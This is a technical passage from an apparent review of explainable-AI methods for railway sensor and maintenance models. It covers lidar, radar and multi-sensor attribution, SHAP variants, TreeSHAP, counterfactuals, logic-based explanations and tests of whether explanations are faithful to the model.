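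Deleting an object's points from a lidar scan doesn't reproduce what the lidar would have recorded if the object had been absent. A pulse that returns from a wall 80 metres away also shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way, so empty space is evidence. Deleting the points on a person leaves a person-shaped gap in the scan, but the beams that hit the person would otherwise have continued to the ballast or the wall behind. A more realistic test would calculate where those beams would have landed and add the missing points.

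A heatmap over points can't show that empty space influenced the detector, because there is no point there to colour. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a clear track because a wet, dark object reflected too little light, so that the most important part of the input is a place with no points. One solution is to divide the space into small boxes and score the influence of each box, including the empty ones. The method should also distinguish boxes that a beam passed through from boxes that no beam reached, because only the first are known to be clear.

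### Radar maps

Radar measures an object's distance and uses the change in frequency of the reflected wave to measure how fast the object is approaching or moving away. These measurements are often presented as a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance on one axis and speed on the other, where bright cells mark strong reflections. The map looks like an image, so image methods such as Grad-CAM will run on it, but moving a bright patch along the speed axis changes the object's speed instead of its position.

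The two axes allow a physical check like the one for bearings. If a train travels at 20 metres a second and the model reports a stationary obstacle 60 metres straight ahead, the explanation should highlight the cell for 60 metres and an approach speed of 20 metres a second. If it highlights a different speed, either the model used another object or the explanation is wrong.

The check is weakest for people on the track, where it matters most. From a moving train, everything stationary ahead approaches at about the same speed, including rails, masts and a person standing on the track. A person walking straight across the track ahead has almost the same approach speed. If a mast is at the same distance as the person, both can fall in the same cell, and no heatmap over the map can show which one the model used.

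Choosing a baseline for radar is also difficult. Radar maps normally contain weak noise everywhere, so a patch of zeros looks unlike anything the radar would record, and noise of the usual strength is a better replacement. Radar signals can also bounce off a wall or another train and produce a false object at the wrong distance. An explanation that highlights the false object may be faithful to the model, but the engineer still has to work out that nothing was there.

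### Measuring each sensor's share

Many obstacle detectors combine camera, lidar and radar, but research on explaining decisions from combined inputs has mostly focused on other kinds of data. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed 55 publications on attention-based models and found that most concerned language, or images combined with language. The most common explanations used attention, which often missed interactions between the types of input, and researchers had no consistent way to evaluate the explanations. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* found a similar gap in infrastructure maintenance, where explanation methods usually handle one type of data at a time.

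Shapley values can divide the credit directly among the sensors. Suppose a detector's confidence that a person is on the track is as follows.

| Sensors available | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Camera | 0.6 |
| Lidar | 0.5 |
| Radar | 0.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.8 |
| Camera and radar | 0.7 |
| Lidar and radar | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.45 for the camera, 0.35 for the lidar and 0.10 for the radar, which add up to 0.9. Removing one sensor at a time lowers the model's output by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. These drops add up to only 0.6 because the camera and lidar partly duplicate each other.

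The camera gets half the credit, but the detector may not need it. If the train brakes whenever the confidence is above 0.5, the lidar and radar together are enough to make it brake. The camera alone is also enough, but the radar alone is not. For a safety engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails, the eight original numbers are more useful than the three shares.

Those numbers depend on what the model receives in place of the missing sensor data. It could treat an empty point cloud as evidence that the track is clear, or a black camera image as a tunnel. A lidar scan from another moment can contradict the camera image, for example when a person appears in the image but not in the scan. The cleanest solution is a model that accepts a "sensor unavailable" signal and has been trained with sensors missing. The test then matches a real failure, provided the sensor reports that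 it has failed.

Adding up the scores from an ordinary heatmap is a poor substitute. A camera image can have 2 million pixels, while a radar map may have a few thousand cells. If noise gives each pixel a score of plus or minus 0.0000001 and the program ignores the signs when it adds them up, the camera's total from noise is 0.2, which is twice the radar's entire share in the example.

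## Explaining decisions based on tables of records

A score for a column is easier to interpret than a score for a patch of ballast or a tenth of a second of motor current, because the table's designer has already divided the input into named parts.

Few explanation methods are specific to tables. O'Brien Quinn, Sedky and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis*, found 128 papers on explainable AI from 2021 to 2023, of which only 12 matched the word "tabular". They were surprised by this, given how many fields rely on tables.

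However, the columns usually carry overlapping information, which removes much of the advantage of naming them. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues concede that the features in their express-train example are probably correlated, so the SHAP scores may misrepresent how the model decides.

### A column and its exact copy

Suppose a railway builds its maintenance table from two databases that both record each component's age. Column 1 comes from the asset register and column 2 from the maintenance system, and they match in every row. The trained model happens to use only the first:

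f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Both columns are scaled to average 0, and today's component has a value of 1 in both. The output is therefore 1, compared with an average of 0, and the Shapley values must divide that difference of 1 between the columns.

The calculation needs the program's expected output when only some of the columns are given. The interventional, or marginal, version fills in the other columns from the whole table regardless of the given values, which breaks the correlation between the given columns and the others. The conditional, or observational, version fills them in using only records that match the given values.

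| Columns the program knows | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Column 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, column 1 raises the output by 1 whether it comes first or second, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever column comes first reveals the age and raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5.

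A rough copy has a smaller effect. If the two columns had a correlation of 0.6 and a straight-line relationship, the conditional scores would be 0.7 and 0.3. Extra copies reduce the credit further. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that, with m redundant columns, the column the model uses keeps only 1/m of its credit, which would be 0.2 with five columns recording age.

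That paper treats the equal split as a failure because four of the five columns have no effect on the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, criticising Shapley values because they don't always give redundant columns matching scores.

### Which version suits which question

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour the interventional version. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the real world, so an input's effect should be measured by changing that input and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP using the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is the correct definition.

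In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) aim to approximate Shapley values more accurately. They warn that treating dependent columns as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on the use. The interventional version shows what the model would do if a value were different, while the conditional version shows how much information that value gives about the output to expect.

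For debugging, the interventional version is usually better. If the asset register sends a wrong age, the model's output will be wrong, however accurate the maintenance system is. A developer can see this risk from scores of 1 and 0, but might conclude from scores of 0.5 and 0.5 that the model can use a second source if the first is wrong.

For diagnosis, the conditional version can be more useful. Suppose the model uses a bearing's vibration and ignores its temperature, but the two usually rise together. An engineer who wants to know what is unusual about the bearing may want to see both.

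Chen and colleagues tested both uses. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, unsurprisingly, because the test altered the inputs much as the interventional calculation does. In the other test, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They identified more of those 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

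The conditional version can also reveal that a model relies indirectly on information its developers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, and the conditional version still assigned credit to it because it correlated with the other columns. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such substitutes.

Neither version shows what causes a component to fail. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires knowing their causal relationships.

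The conditional version is also hard to calculate. If every value in a component's record is unique, such as a mileage of 41,327 km, no other record shares any of its values, so knowing any one column reveals the exact output. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every column then gets the same score, whatever the model does. They suggest counting similar values as matches, but it's unclear how similar they should be. In their test on diabetes records, the model used only three of ten columns, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven.

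People who use SHAP may not know which version they are using. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree only when the columns are independent, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as which version was used.

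Scoring related columns as a group, as Aas and colleagues suggest, is a simple way to avoid much of the problem. In the example, the two age columns together get a score of 1 in either version. A railway could group age, mileage and past faults as "wear", but the score would no longer show which of them the model used.

### TreeSHAP

Many models for tables are ensembles of decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values much faster than a general method. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the interventional version, a tree contributes nothing to the score of a column it doesn't split on. If a table has 30 columns and each of 300 trees uses at most 6 of them, 64 combinations of columns per tree are enough, or 19,200 in total instead of over a billion.

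TreeSHAP also has a "path-dependent" variant that needs no background records. When a tree splits on an unknown column, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. The scores therefore depend on how the tree is arranged.

Suppose a model flags components that are both old and fault-prone. Of 100 training records, 40 are both, 10 are only old, 10 are only fault-prone and 40 are neither. Two trees give the same output for every component, but one checks age first and the other checks faults first. For a flagged component, the path-dependent variant gives 0.45 to whichever column the tree checks first and 0.15 to the other. The interventional variant gives each column 0.3 for both trees.

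Filom and colleagues found a similar reversal in two trees that computed the same function. They also showed that the path-dependent variant estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional scores, even with a very large dataset.

Another objection, raised in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021), is that both variants can credit a column that the tree never checked for the record in question, because their averages include branches that the record didn't take. The paper proposes leaving the tree at the first check of an unknown column, but Filom and colleagues found that this, too, can give different scores for equivalent trees.

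### Counterfactuals that someone could act on

A search for the smallest change that alters the output can easily produce useless advice. Suppose the inspection model calculates

score = 0.02 × age + 0.04 × past faults + 0.001 × days since servicing + 0.01 × degrees above normal temperature

and puts components with a score above 0.70 on an urgent list. A 15-year-old component has had 5 faults, its last servicing was 300 days ago, and it runs 10 degrees too warm. Its score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90.

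The component would have stayed off the list if it had been ten years younger, had never had a fault, or had been serviced 100 days ago. A search meant for maintenance staff should treat age and past faults as unchangeable and vary only the servicing date.

A developer might want the search to change serial numbers too. If changing only the serial number takes a component off the list, the model has probably learned a shortcut, and a search that kept serial numbers fixed would not reveal it. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, say that counterfactuals can help end users but fall short of what developers need. One reason may be that a counterfactual can expose a shortcut without showing how to remove it.

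The search also has to exclude impossible combinations. A component can't have gone longer without servicing than it has existed, and it can't have had more faults this year than in its whole life. If the table has a yes-or-no column for each supplier, exactly one should contain a yes. Engineers can write these rules down, but it's harder to define which combinations are unlikely, such as heavy wear on a new component. One solution is to find the most similar real component that stayed off the list. Its combination of values is certainly possible, although it may differ from today's component in more columns than necessary.

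Causal order matters because some columns affect others. Suppose the temperature rises by one degree for every 30 days without servicing. If the component had last been serviced 150 days ago, it would have been only 5 degrees too warm, and the score would have been 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70. The ordinary search kept the temperature at 10 degrees and therefore gave 100 days. A railway that set its servicing intervals by this figure would service components more often than the model requires.

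Even a realistic counterfactual shows only how different inputs would change the model's score. It doesn't show that earlier servicing would have made the component last longer, because the model may have learned from records in which depots serviced their healthiest components most often.

### Explanations that guarantee the output

Logic-based methods look for a set of values that guarantees the output. An abductive explanation is a set of columns that, with their present values, fix the output whatever the other columns contain. In symbols, X is such a set for a record v if

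for every possible record x: if x matches v in all the columns in X, then f(x) = f(v)

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any column would break the guarantee. One record can have several such explanations of different sizes.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a small formula that could serve as an inspection rule: flag an outdoor component if it's rusty, and an indoor one if it's leaking oil. If a component is outdoors, rusty and leaking, its flag has two abductive explanations. "Outdoors and rusty" is enough to guarantee the flag, and so is "rusty and leaking", because a component with both faults is flagged in either location.

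A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of columns that could change the output if they had different values. Here, removing the rust would be enough, as would moving the component indoors and fixing the leak together.

These rules look like those from Anchor, the older rule-finding method, but Anchor's rules can have exceptions because Anchor finds them by sampling. A program can find logical guarantees quickly for some types of model, but finding them is computationally hard for others. A faster alternative checks only a sample of records, so its guarantee covers only those records.

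An abductive explanation must hold whatever the other columns contain, even if the combination is impossible. In the example with two age columns, the only abductive explanation is column 1. If the program checks only real records, either column is enough by itself because the two always match. Logic-based methods therefore require the same choice between the model and the data as Shapley values do.

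### When the deciding column scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva call a column relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it appears in none. They found models for which Shapley values gave irrelevant columns higher scores than relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no columns and four equally common combinations:

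| Column 1 | Column 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the record in the first row, column 1 guarantees the output and column 2 is irrelevant. Adding column 1 first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, while adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so column 1 gets a Shapley value of 0 and column 2 gets 0.25.

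Correlation between columns can't be the cause of these scores, because the columns are independent and both versions of the Shapley value give the same result. Irrelevant columns can outrank relevant ones in models with more than two columns too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves this for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

One reply is that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things, so they need not agree. In the example, a person who learned only that column 2 was 1 should expect a higher output, and the score of 0.25 reflects that. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, consider this objection but insist that irrelevant columns should get no credit, because changing the output never requires altering one. In response to the objection that their first examples were all yes-or-no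 models, they also give examples with more values and classes.

Another defence of SHAP is its wide use. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who accept that it has limitations but point to its use in leading journals and its 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour. That is fair, but their examples don't show how often the problem affects real models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves it to future research to determine which functions are affected.

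The Shapley values in the example correctly measure what they were designed to measure, but an engineer may see a zero for column 1 and wrongly conclude that the column doesn't matter.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to what the calculation measures, not to Shapley's method of sharing credit. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with 1 if the known columns guarantee the actual output, and 0 if they don't. In the example, column 1 then gets a score of 1 and column 2 gets 0. These scores can't be negative, so they don't show whether a column pushed against the output. They also don't show how far a column moved it.

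Létoffé and colleagues compared their scores with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets and reported "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, but their figures varied by dataset. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements.

### A test on freight records

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested whether explanations of decisions based on tables are stable and faithful. They used a table of 5,964 medical supply shipments with 47 columns, and trained models to predict whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. They left out freight cost and pack price because those columns nearly revealed the answer.

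The study compared seven models, one of which always answered "air" and needed no explanation. To test stability, the study retrained each of the other six models 20 times on different random splits of the data and ranked the columns by SHAP each time. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of columns they shared divided by the number of distinct columns across both lists. If the lists share four columns, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

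The average overlap between retrained versions was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, both tree ensembles, but 0.38 for the least stable neural network. Over all 47 columns, the linear model had the most stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.92, because the many unimportant columns in the ensembles changed rank at random.

Different models agreed much less with each other. Their top-five lists overlapped by 0.44 on average, and one pair, with an overlap of 0.11, shared only one column. Yet the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) offers one reason for such disagreements. In a linear model, a column's score depends only on its own value, while in a tree model it can also depend on the values of other columns.

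To test faithfulness, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five highest-ranked columns with their averages and measured how far the predictions moved.

| Columns replaced | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

Averages suit the 43 yes-or-no columns badly, so a repeat of the test used random real values instead. The changes were 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points. Random values could still produce a shipment with two destinations.

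These results show that SHAP and LIME found columns that the models used. However, most of the 47 columns barely matter, so beating a random choice is easy, and the test doesn't show that the methods ranked the important columns correctly.

SHAP and LIME also gave results that a user could easily misread. For one shipment to Nigeria, quantity had a positive SHAP score but a negative LIME score in most models. Both scores can be right, because SHAP compared the quantity with that of typical shipments and LIME measured the effect of a small change in quantity.

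*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) found much more stable rankings than the freight study did, in models that predict students' answers. With 12 columns, the TreeSHAP rankings from different parts of the data had correlations of at least 0.99. The difference may be due as much to the smaller number of columns as to the method.

Balfaqih and Arief recommend acting on columns that rank highly in every model and checking any that lead in only one. A railway could do the same with its inspection list, but agreement between models wouldn't rule out a shortcut they had all learned from the same data.

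### Models that people can read

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation. A rule list might read: "If the component has had more than four faults, inspect it this month. Otherwise, if its last servicing was over 300 days ago, inspect it this quarter. Otherwise, follow the normal schedule." The explanation of a decision is the first rule that applies and the fact that the earlier rules didn't.

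A generalised additive model gives each column its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s_d(x_d)

An engineer can plot the curve for age and see how much each extra year adds to the score. Unlike a straight line, the curve can stay flat for ten years and then rise steeply. Some versions also include terms for pairs of columns.

Correlated columns can also make a model's formula misleading. If x₁ and x₂ are identical age columns, the models x₁, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ make the same prediction for every real component. The third formula describes its model exactly, but an engineer who read it would wrongly conclude that a higher age in x₂ lowers the risk.

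Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take the same position for railways, for now. In *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, Wala (2024) also prefers interpretable models for power, water and transport systems, and considers generalised additive models especially promising.

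Garouani and colleagues describe disagreement over the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate. Some researchers expect this trade-off, while others say it is uncommon in practice. Wala cites a comparison of five kinds of additive model with black-box models, decision trees and linear regression. The additive models did best on five of the twelve datasets, and the differences were tiny.

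In the freight study, logistic regression, a simple linear model, was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the random forest. That is about 30 more mistakes on a test set of 1,193 shipments. A railway might accept this difference for an inspection list, but it would need to know which components the extra mistakes involved. A simpler model can also be more robust. The bearing rule, for example, detected more faults than three neural networks when the shaft speed changed.

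Developers working with tables have good reason to try an interpretable model before a black box. This is much harder with images. A rule about "past faults" makes sense because the column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel may show a rail in one frame and a person in the next, so people couldn't make sense of a rule list over pixels even though they could read each rule.

One approach uses a neural network to convert an image into named concepts, such as "person" and "on the track", and then applies a readable rule to them. The engineer can check the rule, but the network that supplies the concepts is still a black box. If the network mistakes worksites for vests, the rule will treat an empty worksite as if it contained a worker.

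## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

People can test an obstacle detector against photographs they have labelled. Testing its heatmaps the same way would require a list of the parts of each photograph that the model used, and normally no such list exists.

Some researchers ask people to mark the region that a good explanation should highlight, then score explanations by how well they match it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that this mostly measures plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks to people. If a detector relies on pale ballast, a heatmap that truthfully highlights the ballast scores lower than a false one that highlights the obstacle. A heatmap that always highlights the middle of the picture can also score well. When a heatmap looks wrong, a person can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

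Most tests are therefore indirect. Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full, found more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 of them, and sorted the metrics into 41 families. Eighteen of these families directly measure faithfulness. Few metrics have a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one.

### Deleting the parts that scored highest

The deletion test removes parts of the input one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with everything removed and puts the parts back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the recorded outputs. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests in the paper that introduced RISE.

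Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 on an image with four patches, which an explanation ranks in the order person, rail, ballast and sky. Deleting the patches one at a time in that order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the area under this curve is 0.26. Restoring them in the same order gives confidences of 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, with an area of 0.71. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, giving 0.45. The reverse ranking would score −0.45.

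The test's result depends on what replaces the deleted part, as do many of the explanations it is meant to check. An unnatural replacement can itself lower the model's output. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that tests of this kind often did not reliably distinguish valid heatmaps from randomly generated ones.

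The choice of replacement value can even change which explanation method scores best. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, tested explanations of neural networks trained on two tables, one about life expectancy and one about home loans. When they replaced values with zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, single removal, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. When they added a little random noise instead, the best were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In both cases, the best methods were those whose own calculations most resembled the test.

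Another approach removes the high-scoring parts from all the training data, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the model, but the retrained model may work differently from the original. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that insertion, deletion, the retraining test and a related test called ROAD ranked the same methods differently. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), integrated gradients ranked 5th by insertion and 14th by deletion, although the two tests differ mainly in whether they add or remove the high-scoring parts.

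A developer can also design an explanation to score well on the insertion test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion score directly and then examined the network's internal computation, which the score doesn't constrain. A high score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the output along one series of altered images, but not that the model reached its original output in the same way.

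The deletion test is still useful with some precautions. *MambaLIFT* (2026) ran it on 1,000 images not used to tune the method, first replacing pixels with an average colour, then with a blurred copy of the image. A result that holds for both replacements is less likely to be an artefact of either.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by changing the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't be showing what the trained network learned.

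They also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its combination with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed to remedy coarse heatmaps, also failed. The failing methods produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model.

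With integrated gradients, a bird's shape remained visible in the heatmap after several layers were randomized, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, attribute such lingering shapes to the step that multiplies by the input, which copies the input's structure into the explanation. They also found that conclusions from images didn't carry over directly to text.

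Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a sound method can fail this test because the result depends on the images. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the image, the heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both show the digit, and the trained network's heatmap may be correct. They therefore built tasks with two objects in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the right object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

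Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a further problem with the usual measure, which compares the heatmaps from before and after randomisation and gives a better score when they are less similar. Two heatmaps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score.

The other problem is that a partly randomised network keeps some of what it learned. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make the network respond to it. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, and in one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. In a test that covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance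 propagation substantially outperformed the plain gradient, although the plain gradient had done better in the randomisation test.

Neither group of critics disputes that a heatmap should depend on the model. An engineer can still reject a method if its heatmaps hardly change when every weight is random, provided the images contain more than one object. The engineer learns much less from a pass, and shouldn't use the score to decide which of two methods is better. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to object detectors, the type of model in the obstacle camera.

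### Small changes in the input

If two camera frames are almost identical and the detector gives the same output for both, an engineer would expect similar explanations. A stability test makes many small changes to an input x and records the largest resulting change in the explanation E:

instability = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ within a distance r of x

A blank heatmap gets a perfect stability score of 0. Blurring or averaging a real heatmap also makes it more stable, but *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

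An unstable explanation can also be correct. Suppose the points monitor outputs the smaller of two readings. Its gradient attributes the output entirely to the first reading at (1.00, 1.01) and entirely to the second at (1.01, 1.00). The explanation changes because the output depends on a different reading. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof of a related problem, that methods whose scores change smoothly can fail near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice about how to change the output should switch abruptly.

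Developers may also want explanations to stay the same when they retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly related columns can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose that one model relies more on the column "age" and an equally good model relies more on "mileage". A faithful ranking puts age first for one model and mileage first for the other, so it isn't stable. If the ranking keeps the same order for both models, it is wrong for one of them. Developers can avoid this conflict by giving up completeness and leaving open which of the two columns matters more.

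### When methods disagree

Different methods can explain the same output differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Han and colleagues report that practitioners often settle such disagreements by personal preference. Taking a vote among the methods can also go wrong, although it seems more objective.

Suppose a maintenance model computes a score by multiplying a wear reading by 5 and a temperature reading by 1, then adding the results. The wear reading is 0.1 and the temperature reading is 2. The gradient is 5 for wear and 1 for temperature, so it ranks wear first. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, Shapley values and single removal all give 0.5 for wear and 2 for temperature, so they rank temperature first. A majority vote among the four methods would put temperature first, but only because three of them measure the same thing. An engineer who wants to know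 which reading would change the score more if it rose by 0.1 needs the gradient.

Han and colleagues found these two groups in their data. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations to each other. LIME, KernelSHAP, single removal, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input formed the other group. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. Disagreement between groups may only mean that the methods compare the input with different things, as when SHAP and LIME gave opposite signs in the freight study.

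### A benchmark with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building artificial data in which they can measure the importance of each part of the input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for images, time series and tables in September 2026. They tested nine explanation methods against what affects the model's output, whether or not it is a good reason for that output.

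The images were black silhouettes of artificial birds from 47 classes, and the model's training had included birds with missing parts. To measure the importance of a wing, the program removed it, recorded how much the model's output fell, and assigned that value to every pixel of the wing.

For the time series, the program traced each bird's outline and recorded the distance from the centre to each point along it, giving up to 1,251 readings. Removing a wing from the picture changed the corresponding stretch of the series. The tables had three columns, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A column's importance was the change in output when its value fell by one step.

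The main measure, similarity, scales the explanation and the answer key so that each adds up to 1, then sums the smaller value for each part. If the key is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the explanation is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect explanation gets 1. For images and series, the table also gives the AUC, which measures how well the scores separate important places from randomly chosen ones, with guessing getting 0.5.

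| Method | Images, similarity | Images, AUC | Series, similarity | Series, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
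| TSHAP, sliding window | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| TSHAP, merged regions | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, and LORE gets its scores from a simple model fitted to altered records near the original. Only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three data types.

The way the reference answers were computed almost guarantees the gradient's high score of 0.980 on tabular data. They are based on the change in output after a step of 0.01, which is very nearly 0.01 times the gradient, and the scaling removes the 0.01. The other methods mostly measured the effect of replacing a value with zero, which can be very different.

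The formula behind the table's labels shows how large the difference can be. It adds 0.5 × sin(πx₁/2), 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) and 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2), and the label is "yes" if the total exceeds 0.6. In a record with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first column contributes 65% of the total relative to zero. But its curve is flat at 1, so a small step there changes almost nothing, and the key gives the column almost no importance. If the model followed this formula exactly, an explanation that perfectly reported each column's contribution relative to zero would have a similarity to the key of only 0.35.

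The study also gives no similarity score for an uninformative explanation, and that score can be high with only three columns. If every way of dividing the total among three columns is equally likely, two random divisions have an average similarity of 0.60, and an explanation that always gives each column a third averages 0.70 against a random division. The real answer keys won't be distributed exactly this way, but LIME's 0.560 and KernelSHAP's 0.601 could well be no better than chance at matching this key.

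KernelSHAP had the same budget of 25 samples for tables as for images. That is probably enough for three columns, which have only eight combinations, but the image results may be due more to the small budget than to the method.

In the time series, KernelSHAP treated every reading as a separate feature, and its similarity was 0.007. An explanation that put its entire score on nine of the 1,251 readings would get about the same similarity if the key spread importance evenly. This is good evidence against scoring single readings, but little evidence for or against calculating exact Shapley values for the three windows of a points movement.

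Bird outlines are also a poor substitute for motor current or vibration data, because they have no sensor noise and no order in time. The model that classified them had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63, compared with 0.98 for the table model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues rightly reply that even a poor model has an answer key, because the key records what the model does. But a method that explains a poor model well might not do as well on one that a railway would use.

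On images, the two measures rank the methods in almost opposite order. LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into patches, which separates the bird from the background. This is enough for a high AUC, even if the scores for the wings and beak are wrong. LIME also ranks first on a third measure, which penalises differences between the two distributions. The other methods differ little in similarity compared with the variation between images, which was about 0.4 for most of these methods.

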